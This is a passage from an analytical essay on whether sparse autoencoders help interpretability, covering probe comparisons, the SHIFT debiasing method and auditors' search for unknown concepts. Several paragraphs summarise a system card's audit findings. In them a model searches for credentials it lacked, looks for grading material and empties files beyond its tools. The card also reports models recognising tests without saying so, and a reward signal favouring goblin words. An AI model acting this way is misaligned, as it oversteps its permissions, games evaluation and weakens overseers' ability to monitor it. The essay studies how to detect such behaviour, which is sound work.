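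Peng and colleagues say that a reconstruction holds strictly less information than the activation. That is true of the activation as a whole, because reconstruction is imperfect, but the lost information may not concern the concept being tested. If it doesn't, the reconstruction holds as much information about the concept as the activation does, and a sufficiently good SAE probe could match a probe on the activation.

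The bound also applies only when both methods use the same activations. A probe that reads latents across a whole text can therefore outperform a dense probe that reads only the last token, as happened in part of the Anthropic comparison on biological weapons.

Researchers also use simple classifiers, not the best possible ones. The commenter argued that SAE latents are basically linear, so a probe on them can learn only a subset of what a linear probe on the activation can. If the encoder were exactly linear, this would be correct. A probe with weights $v$ on latents $Wx$ computes

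$$v \cdot Wx = (W^{\top}v)\cdot x$$

which is itself a linear probe on $x$. But an actual encoder sets negative values to zero. Suppose the activation has a single entry $x$, and the concept is present whenever $x$ is above 1 or below −1. No single cut-off on $x$ separates the two classes. The latents $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x-1)$ do separate them, because their sum is positive exactly when the concept is present. An SAE probe can therefore beat a linear probe even with unlimited data. Against the toolkit in the 113-task study, this advantage would have counted for less, since some of the ordinary methods there were not linear either.

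Apart from such cases, an SAE probe can win only when data are limited. The error of a trained probe $\hat h$ above the lowest achievable error has two parts:

$$\mathrm{err}(\hat h) - \mathrm{err}^{*} = \big[\mathrm{err}(h_F) - \mathrm{err}^{*}\big] + \big[\mathrm{err}(\hat h) - \mathrm{err}(h_F)\big]$$

Here $h_F$ is the best rule that the type of probe can express. The first bracket is the error due to the probe's inability to express a better rule, and no amount of data reduces it. The second is the error due to learning from a finite sample, and it shrinks with more data.

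Suppose a dense probe's error rate is 1% at best, but 9% when trained on 20 examples and 2% when trained on 1,000. An SAE probe that uses a few latents has a higher minimum, 4%, but needs fewer examples to get near it, so its error rate is 7% with 20 examples and about 4% with 1,000. The SAE probe is therefore more accurate with 20 examples and less accurate with 1,000. This is the reasoning behind the scarce-data tests in the 113-task study.

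But choosing the latents also takes data. Suppose each of 131,000 latents were active on a random 5% of texts. With two positive and two negative examples, about 300 latents would be active on both positives and neither negative by chance. Real latents aren't random, and some are active much more often than others, but in a large dictionary, many irrelevant latents could still happen to match a small set of labels. This may partly explain why SAE probes brought no average gain even with very little data.

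A training set can lack variety, however large it is. If every harmful example is an instruction and every question is harmless, a million more examples like these won't show whether harm or grammar is the real cue. The inequality doesn't determine which probe will do better on new data where harm and grammar don't coincide. That depends on which cue each method tends to pick up, so the DeepMind team's prediction was reasonable even though the bound was already known.

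### What sparse probing tests

These experiments didn't test open-ended discovery, so the argument is correct on that point. That doesn't mean they provide no evidence about SAEs, because researchers also hoped SAEs would be useful for other things.

Nanda made this point on X after the DeepMind post appeared. Tom McGrath, another interpretability researcher, had written that unsupervised learning excited him because it was the only way to learn something new. Nanda replied that researchers had originally hoped SAEs would not only find "unknown unknowns" but also represent them crisply and, ideally, break activations down completely. He wrote that finding unknown unknowns was still promising but was a weaker claim on its own, and that his team had tested the other claims.

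Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disagreed that they had. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly and completely into concepts people understand, he would not necessarily expect probes on a few latents to generalise much better than dense probes. He thought the experiment instead tested the hypothesis that a classifier generalises better if it depends on a small number of sensible concepts, which isn't really a claim about SAEs, or even about neural networks. He thought the arguments for that hypothesis had been fairly weak, but he was glad somebody had tested it.

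An SAE could do everything its advocates hope for and still lose to a dense probe on unfamiliar requests. Suppose a model represents harmful intent as a hundred separate concepts, such as asking for a weapon, a forged document or a stalking method, and the SAE has a perfect latent for each. If the training examples cover only 20 of these concepts, a probe on the 20 matching latents fits the training data perfectly but misses the other 80 kinds of harm. A dense probe might do better if the hundred concepts happen to share some direction in the activations, which it could learn from the 20.

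Smith and colleagues had raised a similar doubt in the post itself. They conceded a good part of Marks's objection when they wrote that, in hindsight, they were much less sure that even an optimal SAE should beat linear probes on unfamiliar data.

In his reply to Marks, Nanda put more weight on the size of the gap between the methods than on which one had won. He would have been content if SAE probes had lost narrowly to dense probes. But a clear gap suggested to him that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent is not a single concept in the model or because the SAEs were bad. He added that his team disagreed about how much weight the experiment deserved. His own change of mind was also based on known faults in SAEs, such as missing concepts and latents that fail to activate on many texts where they should.

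Marks is right that a perfect SAE could still lose to a dense probe, but the gap is harder to dismiss. If the dictionary had contained a clean latent for harmful intent, that latent alone should have come close to the dense probe. In fact, the best single latent could not even fit the training data. Either of Nanda's explanations would be bad news for anyone hoping to find harmful intent in the dictionary. Only one of them means that the SAE misdescribed the model, and we can't tell from the probing result which one is correct.

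Marks also thought that many of these results bore on interpretability in general rather than on SAEs in particular. He did not regard a probe as interpretability if it served only as a classifier and nobody looked at its direction. When such a probe beat an SAE, he took this as a sign that interpretability in general was less needed for that task. But reading what a linear probe responds to, as Kantamneni and colleagues did when they rediscovered the full stops, is arguably interpretability too. In that case, a better result from the probe only favours one interpretability method over another.

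He thought a probing experiment would have been fair if a person had read the latents and used that understanding to keep some and exclude others. That would have let the method benefit from its supposed advantage, that people can understand it. The sparse probes used the labels to select latents, without anyone interpreting them. The 113-task study came closest to his proposal when it tried discarding latents with irrelevant descriptions, which helped only a little.

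Another reply in the thread, apparently from one of Nanda's colleagues, compared SAEs to unsupervised techniques such as clustering. Both give a quick first view of a dataset or model but often divide the material awkwardly, and a supervised method will probably do better once an investigator has a hypothesis. On this view, we should expect probes to beat SAEs at that later stage. It remains unclear whether SAEs are better at generating hypotheses than other methods, including those that need no access to the model's internals.

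Marks agreed with most of this and said he had always treated SAEs as fancy clustering. But he realised that many people had seen them as a route to "enumerative safety", a plan that requires an exhaustive and accurate account of what a model computes. He wrote that those people probably did need to change their views a lot. So how much the negative results should change someone's mind depends on what they had expected of SAEs.

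### A known concept without labels

Peng and colleagues' two-way division leaves out a third situation, which the label argument tends to hide. An investigator may know exactly which concept matters and still have no examples that isolate it. Marks guessed that most of the value of interpretability lies here, in overseeing what a model is thinking when no available data separate good thinking from bad, and that only about 35% comes from discovering problems nobody had anticipated. For example, a model might report what it believes, or what it expects its human supervisor to believe. If the supervisor can't tell which it is doing, nobody can label examples of each, even though everyone can name the difference.

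His worked example comes from *Sparse Feature Circuits*, a 2024 paper he wrote with colleagues. They wanted a classifier that could tell from a short professional biography whether its subject was a nurse or a professor. In the training set, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so a classifier could succeed by detecting gender. In the test set, gender no longer predicted profession. The researchers knew that gender was the problem, but they did not let themselves use biographies of male nurses or female professors, or any labels for gender.

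*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* (2025), a post by Tim Hua, describes the steps of their method, SHIFT:

1. They trained a linear probe on the biased biographies, using activations from Pythia-70M averaged over all the tokens.
2. They estimated which SAE latents had the most effect on the probe's accuracy.
3. A person read those latents and judged whether each was relevant to profession.
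4. They switched off the latents judged irrelevant.
5. Optionally, they trained the probe further on the same biased data with those latents off.

The original probe was 63% accurate on the balanced test set. Switching off 55 latents raised this to 88.5%, and further training raised it to 93%, the same as a probe trained on data in which gender and profession were unrelated. Labels for profession were plentiful, but they couldn't distinguish profession from gender. A person made up for the missing labels by interpreting the SAE's latents, which a dense probe given the same material would not have made possible.

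In 2025, Marks argued that interpretability researchers should test their methods on practical tasks, and he distinguished three grades of comparison. In one of them, the fair fight, the competing methods get the same materials. His experiment on biographies was a fair fight because it compared SHIFT only with a concept bottleneck, a classifier that has to work through a list of concepts that people named beforehand. He could think of no other method that would run on those materials.

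In a "no-holds-barred" comparison, competitors may use anything available. Here they could collect or generate biographies of male nurses, and Marks said that SHIFT would certainly lose to that. A demonstration "in the wild" concerns a problem that arises in real work, without restrictions imposed for the experiment. Marks asked researchers to aim for fair fights, even on toy problems, because winning one is already evidence that a method's insights are real.

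By this standard, the comparison between SAE probes and dense probes was fair, and the SAE probes did worse. Marks disputes whether anyone had a good reason to compare them on labelled tasks. In *Principles for Picking Practical Interpretability Projects* (2025), he argues that if researchers can easily observe a problem in a model's behaviour, ordinary machine learning will usually fix it better than interpretability will. He thinks interpretability is unlikely to help train a better classifier when there is good labelled data that resembles the data the classifier will be used on. It might help if every available example contains a misleading cue. He mentions a chest X-ray classifier whose pneumonia cases all come from one hospital and whose healthy cases all come from another, where getting better data might mean moving sick patients between hospitals.

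This improves on the fairness premise in the original argument. Withholding labels from the baseline is justified if people are actually unable to get them, not merely because SAEs would look better without them. One participant in the thread told Marks they doubted that such a shortage would arise in practice if people put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability. Marks himself advises people outside research to try getting better data first.

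Hua had missed a competitive baseline in his own attempt at a fair comparison. He deleted the gendered words from the biographies (pronouns, possessives and titles such as "Mr") and trained an ordinary linear probe on what was left. The probe was 93.7% accurate on the balanced test set, slightly better than SHIFT, and 89.2% accurate on the group where it did worst. This baseline needed no gender labels or SAE, but it did require knowing that gender was the problem.

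The match is a little looser than it sounds, because Hua got 93.7% by reading layer 1 of the model. At layer 4, which Marks and colleagues had used, word deletion gave 86.5%, short of SHIFT's 93%. But Hua also showed that much of SHIFT's effect came from individual words. Switching off only the 10 of SHIFT's 55 latents that came from the SAE that reads the model's representation of each word before any layer has processed it gave 85.6%, against 88.5% for all 55. He concluded that the biographies were too easy a test, not that SHIFT was a bad method.

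Marks accepted the result in a comment under the post. He said a practical test can show whether a method works as intended and whether it beats simpler methods. SHIFT had worked as intended, since switching off the latents had stopped the probe from using gender. It had not beaten simpler methods, a criterion he thought people underrate. He also warned against defending SHIFT by arguing that it would still work on harder cases where deleting words would fail. If SHIFT had succeeded only because it amounted to deleting words, it might fail on those cases too. He called the evidence that SHIFT would work more generally "very weak" and said that only tests on other tasks could settle the question.

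The same warning applies to the argument about labels. Even if a supervised probe would be helpless without labels, the claim that an SAE would not be needs its own evidence. The DeepMind team seems to have moved towards tasks that could provide such evidence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a later post from the team, suggests tests that include working out the hidden goal of a model that researchers have trained to have one.

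Marks mentioned one remaining advantage of SHIFT, which he called minor. A person reading the latents might notice a misleading cue that nobody had suspected, whereas deleting gendered words requires knowing about gender first. The biographies experiment could not measure this advantage because Marks and colleagues had built the training set around gender and already knew it was the misleading cue.

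## What makes a concept unknown, and whether auditors lack labels

People can fail to anticipate a concept in several ways, and in some of these cases labels for it are easy to make. The critics, however, assume that someone looking for an unanticipated concept has no labels for it.

In a footnote, Peng and colleagues define an unknown concept as one that the researcher cannot specify as the answer to the question being asked, though it may be familiar once someone points it out. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is but not that it predicts how many clicks a headline gets. They add that a language model may already represent the concept, so the task is to find the right one among many.

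By this definition, a concept is unknown only relative to a person and a question. Surprise is unknown to a researcher who asks what attracts clicks, but it would be known from the start if the same researcher asked which headlines express surprise. The definition also covers situations that pose very different problems for an auditor.

### Four situations

| Situation | What the investigator lacks | Example |
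|---|---|---|
| Expected concept | At most a good detector | Harmful intent in users' requests |
| Unsuspected concept | A reason to think it matters here | Surprise in headlines, stray brackets in a dataset |
| Unlisted concept | The idea, though ordinary words would express it | Goblins in a chatbot's metaphors |
| Unnamed regularity | Any ordinary word that fits | A latent that combines risky code with something like disapproval |

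Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose to look for harmful intent partly because other people care about detecting it. Collections of harmful requests already existed. The team did not know to look for the question marks and stray brackets in their datasets until they read the SAE latents. A single text search can label every request that contains a question mark, but they had no reason to run one before then.

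OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the best recent example of an unlisted concept. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few goblins and gremlins in the model's answers asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%. The rise did not look alarming, and OpenAI returned to it only some months later, when GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures even more often. Responses to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". OpenAI then found that a reward signal meant to encourage that personality had given higher scores to answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets it checked.

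Everyone knows what a goblin is, but hardly anyone would have thought to check a new model for goblins. Once the researcher suggested it, a word count was enough to supply the labels. OpenAI doesn't describe examining the model's activations. The hard part was thinking of the concept, which is the only part a dictionary of latents might have helped with.

Whether a concept is unsuspected or just unlisted depends on who writes the list and how long it is. A practical test is whether a careful person or a language model would include the concept in a list of, say, a thousand candidates written before looking at the data. Such a list would include surprise, since anyone who thinks about headlines would think of it. It would probably include question marks too, at least if it covered formatting, but it would not include goblins.

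An unnamed regularity is harder to illustrate, because an illustration has to describe it. The commenter's "schmarmful intent", a model's own near-equivalent of harmful intent, was hypothetical. A real candidate appears in the system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Auditors studied a latent described as "unsafe and risky code" in a session where an earlier version of the model had searched for credentials it lacked. When they weakened the latent, the model stopped searching and worked on its task by ordinary means. When they strengthened it, the model also searched less, but because it often refused and flagged the task as unsafe. With some other latents of this kind, moderate strengthening made the bad action more likely, and only greater strengthening suppressed it.

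The auditors concluded that these latents carry both the content of a forbidden action and a negative connotation. The ten emotion directions most similar to the risky-code latent were all negative and agitated, though the similarity was weak, with a cosine of 0.13 for the closest three (1 would mean the same direction). "Risky code" fairly describes where the latent is active, but that label would lead an investigator to predict the wrong effect from strengthening it. English has no word for the combination of content and connotation.

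### Where the published successes fall

Most of the successes that Peng and colleagues cite concern unsuspected concepts. In data on which of two chatbot answers people prefer, researchers used SAEs to find that toxic answers often won and that answers emphasising environmental sustainability often lost. Toxicity is on every auditor's list, and the news was the direction of the preference. When a model wrote a rhyming couplet about a hungry man and a carrot, researchers at Anthropic found a unit for "rabbit" active at the end of the first line, although the word only came at the end of the second. Again the concept is familiar, and the researchers learned when the model used it. (They used a close relative of SAEs.)

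Two other examples look more like unlisted concepts. One group compared two sizes of the open model OLMo 2 and found that the larger was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would". The researchers who studied rhyme also looked at how a model adds 36 and 59. They found a unit for sums of roughly 40 plus roughly 50 working alongside one for the final digit 5. Both concepts are easy to describe afterwards, but few people would have thought to test for them.

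None of the examples is an unnamed regularity, and the method could hardly have produced one, because Peng and colleagues define a concept by its description in natural language. If a latent tracks something we have no words for, its automated description will either be vague or name something similar, and a check against annotated texts will then fail or confirm the wrong thing.

Some SAE designs go further and discourage such latents during training. Smith and colleagues observed that current SAEs contain latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens and often seem uninterpretable. The usual sparsity penalty counts how many latents are active on average and doesn't care whether a few of them are active constantly. They tried a penalty that does. If $\omega_i$ is the share of tokens on which latent $i$ is active, the penalty is

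$$\lambda \sum_i \omega_i\left(1 + \frac{\omega_i}{\omega_0}\right)$$

where $\omega_0$ sets the frequency at which the extra charge starts to matter. With $\omega_0 = 0.01$, a latent active on 20% of tokens costs 21 times what it would under the usual penalty, and one active on 0.1% of tokens costs only 1.1 times as much. The frequent latents largely disappeared, at a small cost in reconstruction. Automated descriptions became no worse on average, and by some measures better, once the team weighted each latent by how often it was active.

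A commenter asked how anyone knew that the frequent latents were not parts of a concept that spans several dimensions, in which case each would look meaningless on its own. If so, removing them would raise the interpretability score but make the dictionary a worse account of the model. One of the researchers replied that something like that was quite plausible, and that they had released the method as an idea for others to build on. The standard measures of quality therefore work against using SAEs to discover concepts that people lack.

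### Making labels from a list of suspicions

An auditor with no labels can often produce them. Suppose she has 10,000 transcripts of a model at work, 500 of which ended badly, and wants to know what the bad ones have in common. Suppose also that 20 concepts really do distinguish them. With the help of a language model she could proceed as follows (all the numbers are invented):

1. She asks the language model for 1,000 concepts that might explain the failures, from "the user is in a hurry" to "the task involves deleting files".
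2. For each concept, the language model writes 50 pairs of short texts that describe the same situation with and without the concept. That makes 100,000 labelled texts.
3. She runs the audited model on these texts and trains one probe per concept, for example with the difference of means.
4. She scores all the transcripts with all the probes, and keeps each concept whose scores differ between good and bad transcripts by more than chance would produce 1% of the time.
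5. She has the language model annotate fresh transcripts for the remaining concepts, and repeats the comparison without the probes.

Say the list contains 14 of the 20 concepts, and the probes are good enough to pick up 11 of those. The 986 irrelevant concepts produce about 10 false alarms, so she has 21 candidates after the fourth step. The fifth removes nearly all the false alarms, because few of them will pass by luck a second time. Real concepts are correlated with one another, so in practice more irrelevant ones would get through, but she ends with roughly 11 of the 20 concepts and has labelled no examples by hand. The share she finds is the product of two factors:

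$$\frac{11}{20} = \underbrace{\frac{14}{20}}_{\text{on the list}} \times \underbrace{\frac{11}{14}}_{\text{detected}}$$

Better probes can raise the second factor to 1 at most, which would give her 14 concepts but not the other six.

Part of this procedure is routine. Wu and colleagues made the labels for *AxBench* this way, though they took their list of concepts from SAE descriptions. Anthropic's Mythos Preview card used an automated pipeline to build its pairs of contrasting prompts.

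Peng and colleagues would probably count this as work on known concepts, since they say that concept bottleneck models need concepts that are known beforehand, "either by an expert or an LLM". But the auditor could not have said which of the 1,000 candidates was the answer to her question, so by the definition in their footnote all 11 concepts she found were unknown, and she found them with supervised probes. A concept on a list of 1,000 is in much the same position as one in a dictionary of 16,000 latents, because in both cases the investigator has to work out which candidates matter.

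An SAE's usefulness for discovery therefore depends on how many relevant concepts are in its dictionary but missing from a good list. Suppose the dictionary has a usable latent for 12 of the 20 concepts, and 9 of these are also on the list. The SAE then adds three concepts, three more are in neither place, and the other 14 are already on the list. A dictionary could cover fewer concepts than the list and still be worth having if it covered different ones. An SAE also doesn't require guessing concepts in advance, which may save a good deal of work. Generating candidate concepts is a separate skill from writing examples of them, and a language model might do it badly. In the headline study, prompting a language model for hypotheses did worse than using an SAE.

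The procedure can't find a concept that neither a person nor the language model puts on the list. If the language model comes from the same developer as the audited one, or had similar training, it may well miss the same concepts. The procedure also can't find a regularity that has no name, because the auditor has no way to ask for examples of it. But a listed concept can lead a reader to an unlisted one. OpenAI was looking into overfamiliarity when it counted goblins. An auditor who had a probe for whimsical language and read the highest-scoring answers would probably have noticed the goblins too.

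### What auditors looked for in 2026

The Mythos Preview card describes a large search of this kind. Anthropic began with a list of concepts that included reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended), unsafe behaviour, deception, evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that someone is testing it) and distress. The auditors used the generated pairs to find the SAE latents that corresponded to each concept, and added other latents they had noticed while reading transcripts. During training they regularly sampled transcripts and flagged any where one of these latents reached the top 1% of its usual range. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed uninteresting ones, such as those where the model was writing fiction about deceit. People then read the most worrying groups.

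So the auditors had labels for most of what they searched for, and they used an SAE anyway. They knew the concepts in advance but not which episodes would contain them. In one flagged transcript, the model searched the file system for material on how its work would be graded. In another, a latent for guilt over wrongdoing was active while the model emptied files that it had no tool to delete. The tool was missing because of a bug in the training scenario, which nobody had been looking for. A search for known concepts can therefore uncover facts that nobody expected. Anthropic does not report how many of these episodes dense probes trained on the same labels would have caught.

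To find out what makes the model take destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, the auditors in the card added many directions to its activations, some from SAE latents and some from generated text. The directions for emotions came from stories about characters who feel them. Strengthening calm and contentment made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often, while frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect. Anthropic calls this "somewhat unexpected". Auditors can think of calm as a concept without an SAE, and here the labelled stories were enough to show that it affected destructive actions.

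Auditors also found an unlisted concept by reading transcripts to explain an odd score. They had told models to take a certain action, such as using a variable called "foo", in 1% of cases, and each prompt contained a random identifier that the model could use to decide. Across 4,000 attempts, the ideal was about 40 actions, but Claude Opus 4.5 took the action 19 times, Opus 4.6 took it 8 times and Mythos Preview took it twice. In the transcripts, the models devised a sound rule based on the identifier's last digits, then reasoned their way to another method when the rule required the action. The auditors named this "yes-aversion" and do not know why it was stronger in Mythos Preview.

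Anthropic was investigating similar worries in June 2026, when its system card for Claude Mythos 5 reported interpretability analyses of whether the model is aware that a destructive action is transgressive. These are two cards from one company, and a developer can more easily describe a search for deception than an open-ended one. Still, auditors of frontier models have labels for much of their work. They lacked labels for surprises such as yes-aversion and the goblins, both of which people found by reading outputs.

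### Concepts that someone can name but not isolate

Marks guessed that 35% of the value of interpretability as a whole lies in unanticipated problems. He thought Nanda might put nearly all of the value there, and Nanda had written that most of the attractive uses of SAEs were in generating hypotheses and discovery. Marks gave more weight to concepts that researchers expect but cannot isolate with the available data, such as pneumonia in the X-rays from two hospitals.

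In an earlier post, *Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers*, Marks distinguished two versions of this problem. In the hard version, which includes the X-ray case, the investigator has no data on which the right and wrong classifiers would disagree. In the relaxed version, the investigator has such data but no labels for it. The model that may be reporting its supervisor's beliefs is an example of the relaxed version, since anyone can write questions on which those beliefs differ from its own.

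The list procedure doesn't solve either version by itself. A language model can write a thousand biographies of male nurses, so when the concept is gender in biographies, the participant who doubted that such shortages arise in practice is probably right. X-rays are harder, since the missing images cost money and may be hard to fake convincingly. For the model that repeats its supervisor's beliefs, putting more effort into data doesn't help, because whoever labels the data would already have to know what the model believes.

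It is less clear that an SAE does better. A commenter on the earlier post pointed out that SHIFT, Marks's method for removing gender from the biography classifier, used an SAE trained on a large collection of general text. That text, which was also used to describe the SAE's latents, presumably includes unlabelled examples of male nurses and female professors, which the probe never saw. If the commenter is right, an SAE helps when the isolating examples exist but nobody has sorted them. It would help much less when there are no such examples, which is when Marks's category looks most important.

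The problem arises in real audits, for example when auditors measure evaluation awareness. Anthropic wanted to know how often Mythos Preview recognised a test without mentioning it. The auditors generated prompts that openly described a situation as a test, paired them with the same prompts without that statement, and used the difference between the average activations as a probe. They compared the probe with an activation verbaliser, a language model they had trained to turn an activation into a short text. The verbaliser can invent details, so it is not a gold standard either. The two agreed only weakly, and the auditors described the probe as somewhat noisy. A likely reason is that the probe was built from prompts that mention a test, whereas the auditors had removed scenarios that mention one from their data.

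Anthropic therefore took its figures mainly from the verbaliser. It classified 83.0% of the model's turns in the audits as showing no awareness of a test and 7.6% as showing some, mostly unspoken, and could not classify the remaining 9.4%. Its clearest examples came from transcripts that both methods had flagged. Directions made from similar generated pairs were more useful for steering an earlier version of the model. Suppressing them made it mention tests less often and misbehave moderately more. Generated labels thus gave the auditors a direction that affected behaviour but detected test awareness poorly, and without true labels they could not measure how poorly.

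## Whether known concepts can stand in for unknown ones

Anyone who wants to know how many unanticipated concepts an SAE would find has no true labels to check against, as Anthropic had none for its test-awareness probe. The natural measure is recall, the share of all relevant concepts for which the dictionary has a usable latent, but nobody can calculate it without counting the unknown concepts the dictionary missed. Defenders of known-concept tests can reply that we should measure recall on concepts people can already name and use the result as an estimate for the rest.

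### From one missing concept to many

In his exchange with Marks, Neel Nanda took the clear gap between SAE probes and dense probes on harmful intent as a sign that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. Using this as evidence about discovery requires a further inference that he did not make. Harmful intent is an ordinary concept that matters to a chat model, so a dictionary that lacks it probably also lacks many concepts that nobody has thought of.

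Whether the dictionary lacks the concept of harmful intent is a matter of degree. After Smith and colleagues fine-tuned their SAEs on chat data, the best single latent performed nearly as well as the dense probe in some settings, and probes on five or more latents closed most of the gap. So the dictionary contained much of the information needed to detect harmful intent, but spread over several latents. This is a bigger problem for an investigator than for a classifier, because an investigator reads latents one at a time and might not recognise harmful intent from its pieces.

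The further step, from known concepts to unknown ones, depends on how similar the two groups are. Let $r(f)$ be the chance that a dictionary has a usable latent for a concept that occurs with frequency $f$, and let $p_K(f)$ and $p_U(f)$ be the shares of known and unknown concepts that occur with that frequency. Recall on each group is then

$$R_K = \sum_f r(f)\,p_K(f), \qquad R_U = \sum_f r(f)\,p_U(f)$$

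Suppose a dictionary covers 90% of common concepts and 30% of rare ones. If 80% of the known concepts in a test are common, recall on the known concepts is 78%. If only 20% of the unknown concepts are common, recall on the unknown ones is 42%. An investigator who has separate figures for common and rare concepts can correct for this difference. Other differences are harder to correct for, because the known concepts in a test all have names, and nobody can check in advance whether an unknown concept has a name or how the model represents it.

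Inferring performance on unknown concepts from performance on known ones requires the two to be similar in how often they occur, how easily ordinary words describe them, and how the model represents them. If unknown concepts are generally harder to capture, recall on known concepts is an upper limit on recall for unknown ones. Low recall would then be a reason to reject a dictionary, but high recall would not be enough to approve it. Even low recall would not justify rejecting a dictionary that missed the human concepts only because it had captured the model's own versions of them.

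### Concepts that roughly match the labels

The commenter illustrated this with "schmarmful intent", a concept in the model that agrees with the benchmark's harmful intent 98% of the time. Taken literally, such a small difference explains little, because a latent that agreed with the labels on 98% of requests would nearly fit the training data, and the best latent in the original SAEs could not do that. The difference could matter more on unfamiliar requests, if many of them were ones where the two concepts disagree.

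Larger mismatches do occur. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, tested 36 SAEs for the small language model Gemma-2-2B on a simple known concept, the first letter of a token. They treated each latent as the set of tokens that activate it. For each letter in each SAE, they took the most selective latent that was active on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with that letter, and checked whether the latent's set roughly matched the set of tokens beginning with the letter. The sets matched for only 5% of the SAE-letter pairs. The latent for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", and Zhang and colleagues think it responds to roughly "the letter near the start".

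They also wrote a rule to describe that latent. The rule scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but had an F1 score of only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. So an investigator could check a description on a sample, find that it works, and still be wrong about what the latent does.

These results support the commenter's premise that a latent can be consistent without matching the labelled concept. They don't establish that "b near the start" is a concept the model uses. It could be a product of how the SAE was trained, and the activations alone may not be enough to tell. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, give a small example of why. Suppose an activation takes only two values, $u$ and $v$, each half the time. Two accounts fit this equally well:

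- Each value has its own concept, which is present in half the inputs and always produces that value.
- One concept is present in three quarters of the inputs and produces $u$ two thirds of the time and $v$ otherwise. Another is present in the remaining quarter and always produces $v$.

If an input has the value $v$, the first account identifies the concept with certainty, while the second leaves two concepts equally likely. To choose between the accounts, a researcher has to make an assumption about concepts, such as the one behind SAEs that few are present at once, or bring in other evidence. Testing latents on the model's future behaviour, as the commenter proposes, would supply such evidence.

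### Rare concepts

Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2024 that they kept finding new concepts as they trained larger dictionaries. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) offer an explanation of which concepts dictionaries learn first. (Kenny Peng also co-wrote the position paper in defence of SAEs.) The three assume that every activation is a sum of a few "atomic" directions from a very large set. From this they prove that a dictionary too small to hold all the atoms will approximately recover those most prevalent in its training data, provided it reconstructs activations nearly as well as its size allows. Larger dictionaries add less prevalent atoms.

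The intuition comes from an analogy with vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might save a word by inventing "sidewalktree". But describing a lone tree would then take two words, "sidewalktree" and a word for the absence of a sidewalk, which is as many as it takes to describe the original scene with "tree" and "sidewalk". A limited vocabulary does better with common basic words.

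They tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. In SAEs with about 4,000 latents, about 70% of the latents had a match in every larger SAE. When they trained SAEs on five different collections of text, 26% to 59% of latents matched between any two collections. For principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the main directions of variation, the share that matched was mostly 0% and at most 15%.

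If the theory holds, known concepts mainly need to match unknown ones in how often they appear in the SAE's training text. This makes it hard to extrapolate from most labelled tasks, because their subjects, such as sentiment, sport and grammar, are very common in ordinary text, while an auditor may care more about behaviour that hardly ever appears there. Training the SAE on text in which the feared behaviour is more common may partly solve this problem.

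Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in images. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, they trained SAEs on 56,300 fish photographs and checked for latents that matched ten body parts marked by experts. The more image patches a part occupied, the better its best latent detected it.

The theorem covers dictionaries that are close to the best possible, and actual training may not produce one. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, built artificial 768-dimensional activations from known directions, about 60 of them active at a time, so they could compare the directions an SAE learned with the true ones. With 3,072 true directions, all equally frequent, the learned directions of a standard ReLU SAE had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with the true ones. With 12,288 directions, the average was 0.37 for the ReLU SAE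 and 0.18 for a TopK SAE. Recovery got worse still when some directions were much rarer than others. Nobody knows which of these artificial settings is closest to a real model, so SAE training on a real model might find most of the common concepts or very few.

### Gaps in latents that look sound

An SAE may have a latent for a concept and still miss many of its instances. In 2024 Chanin and colleagues described one cause, which they called feature absorption. For example, a latent for words that begin with "s" may not activate on "short" if "short" has its own latent. Training encourages this because the direction of the "short" latent can include "begins with s", so the SAE needs only one active latent instead of two.

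Zhang and colleagues re-examined absorption in 2026 and found it less clear-cut than the usual account, in which a specific concept takes over part of a general one. In one SAE with about 4,000 latents, the latent for "s" did not activate on 682 tokens that begin with "s". A latent for the fragment "st" activated on 306 of these, but also on "estanding". Of all the latents that took over cases like this, 99.99% fell only partly within the general latent's range, and about half of their tokens did not begin with the letter. So absorption can be an overlap between concepts whose boundaries the SAE draws differently from people.

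Adjusting the SAE helps up to a point. Zhang and colleagues compared SAEs that use progressively more latents per token, and the chance that the general latent was active alongside the specific one rose from 0.41 to 0.91 and then 0.99. But in the SAE with the most latents per token, the general latent had become polysemantic. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg report more encouraging results for larger dictionaries. For prefixes, places and species, they found that general concepts sometimes disappeared as dictionaries grew but came back in larger ones, and that SAEs with 65,000 or 131,000 latents best recovered concepts at every level of generality.

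*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a hard and a soft form of absorption in image models. In the hard form, an active latent for "tennis racket" switches off the latent for "tennis". In the soft form, the "tennis" latent stays on but weakens as the "tennis racket" latent gets stronger. The researchers found that both forms systematically damaged the hierarchies in the SAEs they studied.

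A researcher with labels for which tokens begin with "s" can list the ones that the latent missed. An auditor who learns of a concept by reading a latent sees only the cases where the latent was active, so she doesn't know about the missed cases and her description of the concept leaves them out. If she then counts how often the concept occurs in a model's failures, the count may be too low, and if most of the missed cases are failures, she may dismiss the concept altogether. Annotating fresh texts for the concept would correct the count, but she would do that only after deciding that the concept is worth checking.

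### Dictionaries that differ between training runs

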